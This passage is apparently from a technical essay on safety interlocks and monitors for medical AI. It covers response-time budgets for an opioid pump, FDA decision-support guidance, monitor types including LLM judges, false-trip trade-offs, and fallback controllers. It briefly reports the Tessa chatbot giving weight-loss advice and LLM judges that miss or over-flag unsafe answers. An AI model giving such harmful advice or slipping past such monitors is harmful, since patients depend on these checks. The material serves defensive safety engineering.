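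The one-way channel protects the AI from interference but does not improve its advice. A signature confirms who sent a record, not whether the record is correct, so a wrong weight would arrive intact. Isolation also makes it harder to withdraw a bad model. Srinivasan and Vasu note that a kill signal has to wait for the next broadcast to reach the terminal, even in an emergency. If developers found that the model was recommending dangerous opioid doses, staff would have to switch off each terminal by hand or keep using it until the signal arrived.

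A data diode could, in principle, enforce the gateway's software rule physically. If it let data pass only from the bedside devices to the AI, no fault in the gateway's code could send a command back along that cable. The current prototype could not use a diode because it reads a device by sending it a request. The devices would have to broadcast their readings without a request.

Proposals for off-switches in AI chips address a different problem. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each chip, each of which would halt an essential part of the chip's work unless it had recently received a valid licence. This is meant to prevent unauthorised use, for instance of stolen chips, and the paper leaves licences for specific models to future work. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani,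 2026) considers a complete shutdown too blunt and simulates circuits that slow the chip down instead. It leaves the detection of dangerous behaviour to other research. Neither mechanism assesses individual recommendations, so switching off the chip that runs the morphine adviser would stop its good advice to every patient along with the 20-milligram error, and slowing the chip would only delay the error.

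## How fast must an interlock act?

An interlock must finish responding before the patient is harmed. For a radiotherapy beam, that can mean less than a second. For a drug pump, it usually means seconds or minutes. Most written advice leaves enough time for someone to read and reject it.

The response-time budget is the longest time from the first sign of danger to the end of the response that still prevents injury. Within that time, a sensor has to measure the change, a message has to carry the reading to the monitor, the monitor has to decide, a pump or shutter has to move, and the patient's body has to stop getting worse. If T is the budget, the interlock is fast enough only when:

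t(sensing) + t(communication) + t(decision) + t(actuation) + t(body) ≤ T

Each delay in the sum must be the longest that can occur rather than the typical one, because the network may be slow when a patient stops breathing.

This requirement applies to interlocks that stop something already under way. An interlock that blocks an action until a check passes has no such deadline. If a pharmacist takes ten minutes to approve a morphine order, the patient waits in pain, but no wrong dose gets through in the meantime.

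### Adding up the delays in an opioid pump

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania calculated this sum for the pulse-oximeter interlock, in which a supervising computer stops an opioid pump when the patient's oxygen falls. Mangharam and Pappas's slides on the project, *Physiological Closed-loop Controllers for MDCPS*, list six worst-case delays.

| Source of delay | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Pulse oximeter processes its signal | 1 s |
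| Network carries the messages | 0.5 s |
| Supervisor decides | 0.2 s |
| Pump processes the command | 0.1 s |
| Pump comes to a stop | 2 s |
| Patient responds to the change in drug | 10 s |
| Total | 13.8 s |

The patient accounts for nearly three quarters of the total time and the supervisor for about 1.5%. Replacing the supervisor with a circuit that decided instantly would reduce the total only to 13.6 seconds.

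The 2012 version of the slides omits the patient's 10 seconds, which lowers the total to 3.8 seconds. The longer total is the better guide to safety, because drug already in the body keeps acting after the pump stops. Even 10 seconds is probably too short for morphine, because it passes slowly from the blood into the brain.

The next step is to calculate how much time the patient has. The slides use a simple model in which oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's oxygen-carrying capacity in use, falls quickly at first and then levels off:

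SpO₂(t) = Cmin + A·e^(−αt)

Cmin is the level at which the saturation would settle, A is its initial height above that level, and α (alpha) sets how fast it falls. Suppose the saturation crosses the alarm level H1 at time t1 and the critical level H2 at time t2. Then:

H1 − Cmin = A·e^(−αt1)

H2 − Cmin = A·e^(−αt2)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes A, and taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives the time between the two levels, which the slides call tcrit:

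tcrit = t2 − t1 = (1/α) · ln[(H1 − Cmin) / (H2 − Cmin)]

The pump stops in time if the total delay is no longer than tcrit, so tcrit is the response-time budget.

The slides do not give values for these levels, so this example assumes an alarm level of 90%, a critical level of 80% and a Cmin of 70%. The fraction is then 20/10, and the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, so tcrit is 0.69/α. For this to be at least 13.8 seconds, α can be no more than about 0.05 per second. At that rate, the gap between the patient's saturation and Cmin halves roughly every 14 seconds. If α were 0.1 per second, the patient would reach the critical level in about 7 seconds, and the response would finish about 7 seconds too late.

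Leaving out the patient's own lag would shorten the total to 3.8 seconds, and the same calculation would then allow α up to 0.18. The design would look safe for someone whose oxygen falls more than three times as fast as the limit calculated with the lag included.

Designers could gain time by raising the alarm level, but this would cause more false trips. An alarm at 95% would raise the highest safe α from 0.05 to about 0.066. Even an alarm at 100%, which would stop the pump for almost everyone, would raise it only to about 0.08. To protect patients who deteriorate faster than that, designers would have to shorten the delays or find an earlier sign of trouble than falling oxygen.

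### What the simple model leaves out

The formula assumes that α and Cmin are known and constant, but both vary between patients and can change within minutes. If the patient's oxygen were heading for 60% instead of 70%, the highest safe α would drop from 0.05 to about 0.03. A nurse at the bedside cannot read either number from the monitor beforehand.

Mangharam and Pappas acknowledge that people are unpredictable and suggest adjusting the model for factors such as weight. The project also used a more detailed model that tracks the drug through three compartments representing blood and tissues. On a project poster, Pajic and colleagues report that they could solve for tcrit directly only when the patient's parameters were fixed. When the parameters are uncertain, a designer needs the shortest tcrit across the plausible range rather than the value for an average patient.

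One way to look for it is to simulate many different patients. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* describes generating synthetic patients by sampling a model's parameters across a wide range, then testing the closed-loop device on each of them. This is more informative than one calculation with a fixed α, but it covers only the kinds of variation the model includes. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* adds that developers must also characterise how a device performs as the same patient changes over time.

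Besides adding up delays, Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues at Penn combined a detailed simulation of the patient with model checking, in which software examines every possible sequence of events in a simpler model of the system (*Model-Driven Safety Analysis of Closed-Loop Medical Systems*, 2012). They passed timing data from the simulation to the simpler model conservatively, so that any error should make the system look less safe than it is. According to the slides, the model checker confirmed that the pump stops whenever the patient enters the alarming region and that the patient never reaches the critical region.

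Proofs of this kind depend on their timing assumptions. Lee, Sokolsky and colleagues (2012), in *Challenges and Research Directions in Medical Cyber–Physical Systems*, describe a pacemaker controller that stimulates the heart if too long passes without a natural beat. They verified a model of the controller mathematically, but the model treated computation as instantaneous. When they ran the resulting code on a real processor, it missed its timing tolerances. They measured the slowest operations, changed the model to start those operations earlier and verified it again, and the second version passed.

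The sum of delays also holds only if every message arrives. If the network loses the command to stop, the delay has no upper limit. *Toward Patient Safety in Closed-Loop Medical Device Systems*, from the same university, found that a simple controller could not guarantee the patient's safety under certain failures. The Penn group addressed this by giving the pump permission to run only for a limited time, so it stops unless the supervisor renews that permission.

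### Why the slowest responses matter most

An AI model can add a delay that is harder to predict, because the time it takes depends on what else the computer is doing. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) measured tail latency, which is the delay in the slowest small share of cases, on a small computer board of the type a device maker might build into a product.

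Swami ran the same image-recognition model on a board's graphics processor, which had reserved access to the shared memory, and on its general-purpose processor, which had to share its time and memory access with any other programs. He set a deadline of 100 milliseconds per result, which corresponds to a device that updates ten times a second. He then loaded the board with other work, including heavy computation, memory use, wireless connections and writing to disk. He tested each condition with ten runs of 500 images.

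Across 107,500 results, no probability that the model assigned to an answer shifted by more than 0.025 from its value on an idle board. The average time per result stayed at 10.6 milliseconds on the graphics processor, but on the general-purpose processor it rose 7.2-fold, from 14.5 milliseconds when idle to 104.0 under the combined load. The slowest 1% of results there took more than 165.1 milliseconds. A test that checked only whether the answers were right would have missed this slowdown.

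Under the combined load, even the average missed the deadline. Under a lighter load, the average can meet the deadline while some results still miss it. With the general-purpose processor 25% loaded, the average was 33.4 milliseconds, a third of the time allowed, but the 99th percentile was 111.4 milliseconds. At least 1 in 100 results was therefore late, so a device producing ten results a second would miss a deadline at least once every ten seconds on average.

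How much an occasional late result matters depends on the device. Swami's follow-up article, *When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough* (2026), argues that one late result in a hundred is enough to break a real-time control loop. That is true of a loop that must act on every result, but other loops can safely hold their last setting through one missed update, though not through several in a row. Designers of these loops also need to know whether late results come in clusters. Clusters are likely on a busy computer because the load that delays one result is usually still there for the next.

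A late response also becomes more likely as more stages have to work in sequence. If each of five stages is late 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one will be late in about 5% of responses. In a hospital, the delays may not be independent, because a deteriorating patient can set off several alarms and lead staff to connect extra equipment to the network just when the interlock has to act.

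Swami proposes that manufacturers test under load and accept a device only if its outputs remain stable and its 99th-percentile response time meets the deadline. This is better than testing accuracy on an idle machine, but it is lenient for an interlock because it allows up to 1% of responses to arrive late. Swami recognises that some safety cases will need 99.9% or more of responses to be on time. The opioid-pump calculation is stricter still, because it uses the worst case for every delay.

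The experiment is limited evidence about medical devices because the model classified everyday images, the 10 Hz deadline was only representative, and no interlock was involved. The two processors also ran different supporting software at different numerical precision, and the timing on the graphics processor included preparation steps that the other measurement left out. The paper therefore says that the 9.8-fold difference under load cannot be attributed entirely to separate hardware. The later article calls separate hardware the dominant factor, which seems reasonable because the processors' timings were fairly close when the board was idle and diverged only when other programs competed for the board's resources.

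The experiment shows the value of reserving computing resources for a task with a deadline. A monitor on its own small processor would have the same advantage, provided nothing else could slow it down. The experiment does not show that an interlock must be hardware-enforced, because the graphics processor was still running software.

### From a tenth of a second to a year

Published figures for medical uses span a huge range. Only some are response times, but they roughly indicate how quickly each use can require action.

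| Use | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI model in a fast control loop | 0.1 second | Deadline for each result in the experiment by Swami |
| Radiotherapy beam | Less than 1 second | Time in which the Therac-25 probably delivered a fatal overdose, according to Leveson and Turner |
| Opioid pump with an oxygen monitor | 13.8 seconds | Worst-case total delay in the design by Mangharam and Pappas |
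| Low blood glucose alert | 30 minutes | Interval between the readings analysed, in an FDA example |
| Alert that a patient is deteriorating | 1 hour | Interval between the readings analysed, in an FDA example |
| Warning of a heart attack or similar event | 24 hours | Period that the prediction covers, in an FDA example |
| Risk of death after a lung transplant | 90 days and 1 year | Periods that the prediction covers, in an FDA example |

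For the two alerts, the interval between readings can matter more than computer speed, because a danger that begins just after one reading goes undetected until the next. If the opioid interlock relied on hourly oxygen readings from the patient's record instead of a live signal, its worst-case sensing delay would rise from 1 second to about an hour, making the total delay roughly 260 times as long. The patient could die in that time. A hospital that wants a quicker response would gain more from buying continuous monitors than faster chips.

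Insulin treatment has a similar problem. Mangharam and Pappas describe simulations in which a computer applied five insulin guidelines from a hospital's intensive care unit to 30 virtual patients. Some developed dangerously low glucose or wide glucose swings. Lee, Sokolsky and colleagues report that long gaps between glucose checks may cause severe overshooting, because insulin continues at the old rate until the next measurement. More frequent checks would reduce this delay, but insulin also takes time to act, so a controller has to anticipate low glucose.

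### How the FDA treats urgent advice

The US FDA regulates decision support software as a device when its advice is so urgent that the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for it. The 29 January 2026 version of the FDA's guidance does not set a limit in seconds or minutes.

The FDA's examples show how urgency affects whether software must meet device requirements. Software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from information such as blood pressure and smoking history can avoid those requirements, but the same software remains regulated if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A program that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain can also avoid them, while one for acute back pain after an injury can't. Software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant can avoid them too, but not software that predicts death during surgery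 from near real-time measurements so that staff can intervene immediately.

In each pair, the slower program gives a single recommendation, which would normally count as directing the clinician instead of offering options. However, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions.

The agency interprets urgency broadly. It includes alarms for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), advice on whether to transfer a stroke patient to another hospital, and software that uses daily readings to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need hospital care. A doctor might have hours to consider the heart failure prediction, far longer than any interlock on a pump would have to act.

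At a public session in March 2026, published as *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff discussed which clinical decision support software counts as a device. They said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and that some alerts may be exempt. They said software built on a large language model may also be exempt if it lets clinicians review the basis of its advice. Asked about the 24-hour cardiovascular example, they said clinicians would not have enough time to consider the recommendation, but that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours would be denied an exemption for that reason. Developers therefore can't use a fixed number of hours to decide whether their software is exempt.

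The guidance states that urgency increases automation bias, but cites only one paper in support, which M.L. Cummings presented at an aeronautics conference in 2004. This is weak support, particularly because the guidance applies the idea to decisions that take hours. The weakness matters less for decisions that take seconds, because nobody can review the basis of a recommendation in that time, with or without automation bias.

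The guidance decides which software the FDA regulates, and it does not require interlocks. More time for a decision also does not guarantee that anyone will check the advice. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) warn that the January changes could let many generative AI tools reach clinics without FDA review. They also describe a pilot in Utah in which an AI system renews prescriptions autonomously. In such systems, people monitor the AI and take over difficult cases, but the AI has to identify those cases. A prescription renewal would leave plenty of time for human review, but the review might never happen if the AI failed to identify the case as difficult.

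### Which uses need hardware for speed

Radiation beams show most clearly why an interlock must act fast. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler could not have stopped the overdose by hand, and a program that checked the beam once a second might also have been too late. Ultra-high-dose-rate (FLASH) radiotherapy, which delivers radiation much faster than ordinary treatment, leaves even less time. A circuit that measures the beam directly and cuts it off doesn't have to wait for a busy processor or a network.

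Some actions, such as a defibrillator's shock, are over too quickly for any interlock to interrupt. The safeguard for these has to act before the action starts, so a reliable check matters more than a fast one.

Devices that update many times a second, such as some surgical robots, need predictable timing. They may not need a fixed circuit if a dedicated processor can always meet the deadline. Dedicated hardware can also help with communication. The Penn prototype, for example, used programmable logic chips (FPGAs) for its device connections and real-time network.

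For the opioid pump, ordinary software is fast enough. If the supervisor slowed down 7.2-fold, as Swami's general-purpose processor did, its delay would rise from 0.2 to about 1.4 seconds. The total delay would rise from 13.8 to 15 seconds, and the highest safe α would fall from 0.050 to 0.046, a small drop compared with the differences between patients. A supervisor crash would be much more dangerous, but the remedy is a pump that stops without needing an instruction rather than a faster supervisor.

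There is usually even more time when a person reads the AI's advice. In the decimal error, the system recommends 20 milligrams of morphine an hour instead of 2. If the doctor accepted this and nothing blocked the order, the pump would take six minutes to deliver the intended hourly dose. A check in the ordering system would happen before any of the drug flowed, so it would make little difference whether it took a millisecond or several seconds.

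The case for hardware in decision support therefore rests on its independence from the software, which could respond just as quickly. A mechanical cap on the pump would still work if the adviser and its software check crashed together or used the same wrong patient weight.

The kidney error develops even more slowly, over hours. Even a program that ran once every few minutes could stop the pump in time, if it could detect from the available readings that an ordinary dose had become dangerous.

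## How does a monitor decide that an output is unsafe?

A monitor applies a rule to inputs such as a proposed dose, a blood test or an oxygen reading, and either lets the AI's output through or stops it. It can mistakenly stop a safe output (a false trip) or let a dangerous one through (a missed trip). The simplest monitors compare one number with a limit. More complex ones take the patient's condition into account, predict what will happen next, or compare the output with the answers of other AI models.

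### Fixed limits

A fixed limit needs only one value. For example, the monitor trips if the AI system recommends more than 5 milligrams of morphine an hour. For written advice, the nearest equivalent is a list of forbidden words and numbers.

Limits from general guidelines can work for one group of patients and fail for another. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) compared several monitors for automated insulin delivery, in which a controller reads a glucose sensor every five minutes and adjusts an insulin pump. The researchers used two simulators, each with ten virtual patients. In every run of about 12 hours overnight, they introduced a fault, such as a frozen glucose reading or an insulin rate stuck at its maximum. More than a third of the runs led to dangerously high or low glucose.

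One monitor tripped if glucose left the range of 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) or changed too quickly. On the first simulator, it missed 32% of the dangers and tripped on 2% of the safe readings. On the second, it missed none but tripped on 99% of the safe readings, so it would have been useless.

Word lists have a different weakness because people can express the same idea in many ways. In *Preventing Another Tessa*, Reddy and Reddy (2025) tested safeguards for a chatbot like Tessa, which a US eating disorders charity suspended in 2023 after the chatbot gave users weight-loss advice. A filter that looked for dieting terms and calorie figures blocked only 26 of 50 harmful requests. Indirect and disguised requests often got through.

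### Rules that depend on the patient's state

A rule with several inputs can allow a dose for one patient and block it for another. For example, a morphine limit that depended on kidney tests would block a dose that was too high for a patient with poor kidney function, if the record contained a recent test.

The insulin monitor that Zhou and colleagues designed has twelve rules of this kind, based on the patient's glucose, the amount of insulin still active in the body, and whether each is rising or falling. One rule forbids the controller from increasing the insulin rate when glucose is below target and falling while active insulin is above a threshold and rising. It applies even to a small increase that would be far below any fixed maximum.

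The monitor learned each virtual patient's thresholds from simulated faults. On both simulators, it missed at most 2% of dangers and tripped on at most about 1% of safe readings. It gave about two hours' warning on average, at least 1.6 hours more than the guideline limits. But when the researchers tested three patients with thresholds learned from a group of patients, the monitor missed 21% to 28% of dangers. Learning a real patient's thresholds would take several days of data, which a hospital would not have for someone who had just come out of surgery.

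Hospitals already have many rules in their clinical pathways, which set out the steps, timing and targets of care for a condition. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues, 2026) proposes translating these rules into temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. A monitor on a ward robot would then continuously check that the rules are met.

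One example is a patient with high blood pressure who takes pills at 07:00 and 21:00. The pathway requires five blood pressure readings a day, each between 110 and 140, and a fall in pressure one to three hours after each pill. The monitor scores each reading by how far it is inside or outside the limits, so it can rank alerts by severity. A reading of 152, for example, scores 140 − 152 = −12. If the patient opens the pill dispenser again at 21:02, the dose-counting rule trips at once. The rule about falling pressure takes much longer, because the monitor can't establish that no fall occurred until the three-hour window closes just after midnight.

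*Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications* gives only an invented one-day record, and nobody has deployed the system or tested it on patients. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI software for osteoporosis. Its rules would block a screening model if a scan's settings fell outside the model's validated range, or a treatment recommendation if the patient's contraindications (reasons not to give a treatment) had not been recorded. This too is an untested specification. *ClinGuard* (2026), which describes another set of fixed rules for clinical AI, goes slightly further by running its examples on past hospital records, but it does not claim a safety benefit.

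### Predicting where the patient is heading

Two insulin doses that each pass a rule can still be dangerous together if the patient receives the second before the first has finished working. A predictive monitor uses the patient's recent readings and the proposed dose to forecast readings over the next few hours, and trips if the forecast enters a dangerous range.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple version of the rule. For a proposed insulin dose a, let m(a) be the lowest glucose level in the forecast. The monitor counts the dose as unsafe if:

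m(a) < G

Doctors would consider glucose below 70 mg/dL too low, but the monitor sets G somewhat higher to allow for errors in the forecast.

The monitor also has to predict far enough ahead. One of the monitors in the 2021 insulin study predicted only the next five-minute reading, and it prevented 4.3% of hazards. *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) used two neural networks, one predicting 30 minutes ahead and the other two hours, and tested them on two simulators. The 30-minute network missed no hazards on either simulator and tripped falsely in 0.3% of safe runs on one and 1.2% on the other. The two-hour network gave more time to respond, but it missed about 1.5% of hazards and tripped falsely in 6.1% and 3.9% of safe runs. The complete system, using both networks, tripped falsely in 5.4% of 11,095 safe runs.

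These results come from simulations in which the training and test runs contained the same types of fault. Zhou and colleagues also tested KnowSafe's forecasts on two sets of records from real patients, and the typical error was 6 to 8 mg/dL. They could not test its hazard detection on these records because they contained too few hazards.

A forecast can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the effect of a dose. Insulin controllers give more insulin when glucose is high, so a model trained on their records may predict that insulin raises glucose. *From Prediction to Practice* (2026) reports that in simulations, both simple and complex forecasting models predicted the effect of background insulin in the wrong direction. A monitor that relied on such a model might approve an overdose. The same could happen with morphine if doctors give the lowest rates to the frailest patients, because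 the records may then show more breathing problems at low rates than at high ones.

### Disagreement among several models

If several AI models give different answers to the same yes-or-no question, at least one of them must be wrong. A monitor can use this to flag doubtful results without knowing the right answer or having access to the inner workings of the AI system it checks. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) notes that such access is rarely available for commercial products.

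Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built a monitor of this type for software that detects brain bleeding on CT scans. They trained five neural networks on 18,370 scans from a public dataset, then compared the networks' outputs with those of a commercial, FDA-cleared product on 2,919 other scans.

| | Product right | Product wrong |
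|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one network disagreed | 848 | 454 |

If the monitor had tripped on every disagreement, it would have caught 454 of the product's 592 errors (77%) but also tripped on 848 of the 2,327 correct results (36%).

The 138 shared errors are especially concerning because unanimous agreement could give a radiologist false confidence. The study's totals imply that 117 of them were bleeds that all six models missed. Most of the shared errors involved very faint bleeds or other features that looked like bleeding. The manufacturer has not disclosed its training data, so the product and the monitor may also have been trained on some of the same scans.

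To reduce false trips, Fang and colleagues flagged a "no bleed" result only if all five networks disagreed with it. They then estimated the effect in groups of patients with different rates of bleeding, assuming radiologists would correct every flagged error. Where 30% of patients had a bleed, flagging improved the accuracy of "no bleed" results by 3.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. Where only 5% had a bleed, the improvement was 0.41% and the false-alarm rate was 1.4%.

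Flagging worked much better when the product reported a bleed. In the 5% group, it improved accuracy by 38%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. When bleeds are rare, a larger share of the reported ones are mistakes, so the monitor has more errors to catch. A hospital might therefore need different thresholds for its emergency department and its outpatient clinic, and for positive and negative results.

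### A second language model as judge

A language model can read an AI system's advice alongside the patient's record and judge whether the advice is safe. Unlike the simpler monitors, it can assess free text and may catch errors that nobody wrote a rule for, such as blaming a patient's drowsiness from morphine on lack of sleep. In Reddy and Reddy's chatbot test, a judge that read the draft replies stopped all 50 harmful requests, while the word filter stopped 26. But they did not estimate how often the judge would block harmless requests, and they used the same small model to write and judge the replies.

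Other research suggests that false trips can be very common. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a language model labelled 44% of 120 clinical answers unsafe, while a majority of the physician reviewers considered only 6.7% (about eight answers) unsafe. The model caught all of the answers that the physicians considered unsafe, but only 15% of its flags were correct.

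Judges can also be too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that language models rated AI systems as appropriately cautious more often than clinicians did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranked second-best for safety when it judged its own answers, but close to worst when models from other companies judged them. One likely reason is that models from the same family often share training data and gaps in knowledge, as *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) points out.

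The judge also needs enough information about the case. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six judges on 416 runs in which errors had been inserted into the work of AI agents that use electronic health records. When given only the agent's final answer, the judges flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. They were much more reliable when also given the clinical evidence.

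MedGemma, a model designed for medicine, was a worse judge than a general-purpose model and the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. Combining language models with a rule-based checker that used the full patient record worked best, catching 97% of the errors.

### Which monitors are simple enough for hardware?

| Monitor | What it would need for the morphine pump | Could a simple circuit do it? |
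|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | The proposed rate | Yes |
| State-dependent rules | The rate, kidney tests, oxygen readings and other drugs | Yes, if every input arrives as a number |
| Prediction | Recent readings, past doses and a model of the patient | Only with a very simple model |
| Disagreement | Several models trained to recommend doses | No, though a circuit could count their votes |
| Language model as judge | The recommendation and the patient's record | No |

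Zhou and colleagues favour simple monitor logic because engineers can verify it more easily and protect it from tampering. A circuit with individual thresholds would have to store them where the AI's software could not change them. Speed is a less important reason to prefer a simple monitor. On ordinary computers, the twelve insulin rules took about 0.25 milliseconds per check and KnowSafe's networks took about 47, and both are fast enough for a controller that acts every five minutes.

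Hardware can enforce a complex monitor's decision but can't make it. For example, a circuit could keep the morphine pump at its current rate until a separate computer approved the new one.

### When false trips outweigh the benefit

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 recommendations and 100 of them are unsafe. A monitor catches 90% of the unsafe ones and wrongly stops 5% of the rest:

correct trips = 0.90 × 100 = 90

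false trips = 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

Only 90 of the 585 trips, or about 15%, are correct, even though the monitor classifies about 95% of all recommendations correctly.

Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on the harm on each side. Let H be the average harm that a correct trip prevents and h the average harm that a false trip causes. Blocking reduces total harm only if:

495 × h < 90 × H

h / H < 90 / 495 ≈ 0.18

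A false trip must therefore do less than about 18% of the harm that a correct one prevents. A ten-minute wait for a pharmacist to approve a morphine order would probably meet this condition, but withholding an urgent treatment might not. H is lower than the harm of an overdose, because a doctor or nurse would have caught some of the errors anyway.

Most monitors calculate a risk score and trip when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe recommendations but causes more false trips. The table shows this trade-off for the same 10,000 recommendations. It assumes that the scores of safe and unsafe recommendations follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the example.

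| Unsafe recommendations caught, out of 100 | False trips | Share of trips that are correct | Blocking helps if h/H is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 99 | 42% | 74% |
| 90 | 495 | 15% | 18% |
| 95 | 990 | 9% | 9.6% |
| 99 | About 2,700 | 4% | 3.6% |

Each further increase in the number of unsafe recommendations caught adds more false trips than the last. Going from 90 to 95 adds 495 false trips, which is worthwhile only if a false trip does less than about 1% of the harm that a correct trip prevents.

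A monitor can therefore reduce harm overall and still be too strict. Suppose a false trip does 10% as much harm as a correct trip prevents. At the 90% setting, the net benefit is equivalent to preventing about 40 unsafe recommendations (90 − 49.5). At the 73% setting, it is equivalent to preventing about 63 (73 − 9.9), even though the monitor misses more of them. At the 95% setting, the monitor does slightly more harm than good.

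The rate of unsafe recommendations matters just as much. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were unsafe, the original monitor would make 900 correct trips and 450 false ones, so two thirds of its trips would be correct. If only 10 were unsafe, it would make 9 correct trips and about 500 false ones, and blocking would help only if a false trip did less than about 2% of the harm that a correct one prevented. As an AI system improves, a monitor that was once useful can start to do more harm than good unless the hospital raises its threshold for tripping.

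Monitors that check a patient continuously have many more chances to trip falsely. With a false-trip rate of 0.5% per check, 150 independent checks in a night would produce at least one false trip on 53% of nights. False trips probably cluster, which would make the nightly figure lower. The rule-based insulin monitor tripped on at most about 1% of safe readings, but the rate was 10% to 12% when Zhou and colleagues counted longer stretches of each run as single cases.

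The same simulations show that false trips can injure patients directly. Several monitors corrected the insulin dose whenever they tripped, all by the same method. The rule-based monitor prevented 54% of hazards and caused 8 new ones. A machine-learning monitor gave earlier warnings but had far more false trips. It prevented only 40% of hazards and caused 227 new ones.

To choose a threshold, a hospital needs to know how often its AI system is wrong and how many of those errors the monitor catches. Cardoso and colleagues suggest having experts review a percentage of all outputs, which would help estimate the error rate. The monitor's catch rate is harder to estimate when errors are rare. If 1% of recommendations are unsafe, a random sample of 500 would contain only about five unsafe ones, too few to tell whether the monitor catches 90% of them or 60%.

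## What should happen when the interlock trips?

When a monitor trips, the interlock must replace the rejected output with some other response. If the output is written advice, the interlock can leave the screen blank and let the doctor decide unaided. If the output controls a pump or a pacemaker, treatment is already under way, so any response affects the patient, including switching the device off.

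### Six ways to respond

| Response | With the morphine pump | Safe when | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | The 20-milligram order waits for a pharmacist | Waiting does little harm | The patient needs treatment at once |
| Hold the last setting | The pump stays at 1 milligram an hour | The patient was stable on that setting | That setting is causing the harm |
| Limit | The pump runs at its 5-milligram ceiling | The output is only slightly too high | The output is badly wrong |
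| Substitute a default | The pump runs at the ward's usual starting rate | One rate suits nearly everyone | Patients' needs vary widely |
| Switch to a simpler controller | A fixed rule sets the rate from oxygen readings | The simple controller has working sensors | The same fault affects both controllers |
| Hand over to a clinician | An alarm calls a nurse, who sets the rate | Someone can respond in time | Nobody is nearby |

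Reducing an excessive dose to the maximum allowed can be a poor choice when the error is large. If the AI system recommends 20 milligrams an hour instead of 2, a pump that limits the rate to 5 still delivers two and a half times the right dose. If it does so without an alarm, nobody learns that the AI system has failed. Blocking a recommendation so far above the limit is safer, because it is probably a mistake.

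The FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices recommends that manufacturers consider limiting the current delivery rate, how quickly that rate changes, and the total dose over time, including any drug the body has not yet responded to. Sudhakar's lookup table would allow a device to give five permitted doses of morphine in a minute, and a limit on the total dose would prevent this.

Handing control to a person works only if someone is ready to take over. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider how long users take to react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need. A nurse is unlikely to arrive within the opioid interlock's total response time of 13.8 seconds, so the pump has to stop first and then alert staff.

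### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple one. The complex controller performs better, but nobody can fully verify it, so the simple one serves as a backup that engineers have verified will keep the system safe from a known range of starting points. A separate decision module leaves the complex controller in charge only while the system is within that range, and switches to the simple one before the system leaves it.

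In an insulin pump, the complex controller could be an AI system. The simple one could be a fixed program that suspends insulin when glucose is low and otherwise delivers a constant background rate. Let G be the patient's glucose now and a the most it could fall before the next check. Glucose may keep falling after the switch because insulin already in the body is still working, so let b be the most it could fall after that. If 70 mg/dL is the lowest acceptable level, the module switches when:

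G − a − b < 70

Suppose the module checks every five minutes and glucose can fall by at most 3 mg/dL a minute, so a is 15. If the patient has a lot of active insulin, b might be 40, and the module would switch at 125. With little active insulin, b might be 10, and it would switch at 95. These numbers are illustrative. A reading of 125 is well within the usual target range, so a module that used the worst-case margin for everyone would often take control from an AI system that was working well.

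This rule depends only on whether the simple controller could still prevent harm, not on whether the AI's latest dose is sensible, so it is useful for an AI system whose reasoning nobody can inspect. However, it requires a reliable estimate of b, which varies between patients. It also requires a working glucose sensor, because a frozen reading would give the module and both controllers wrong data.

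The module also needs a rule for switching back. If it returned control as soon as glucose rose above 125, it might switch back and forth every few minutes. It could wait until glucose had stayed above 140 for 15 minutes. The FDA's guidance allows for "supervisory layers" that decide when a device changes modes, though it does not mention Simplex by name. The agency recommends that manufacturers define the conditions for entering and leaving each mode, show the user which mode is active, and make sure that switching does not disturb the treatment.

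### Why stopping suits one pump and not another

Stopping a morphine pump needlessly is usually safer than letting it run when the patient is in danger, but a patient who has taken opioids for months may go into withdrawal if the pump stays off for long.

Too much insulin can cause seizures or a coma, but a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin for several hours can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Mangharam and Pappas contrast the two pumps in their slides and conclude that closed-loop glucose control has "no trivial fail-safe mode". A fail-safe device is designed to enter a safe state when a fault occurs, but an insulin pump has no state that is always safe.

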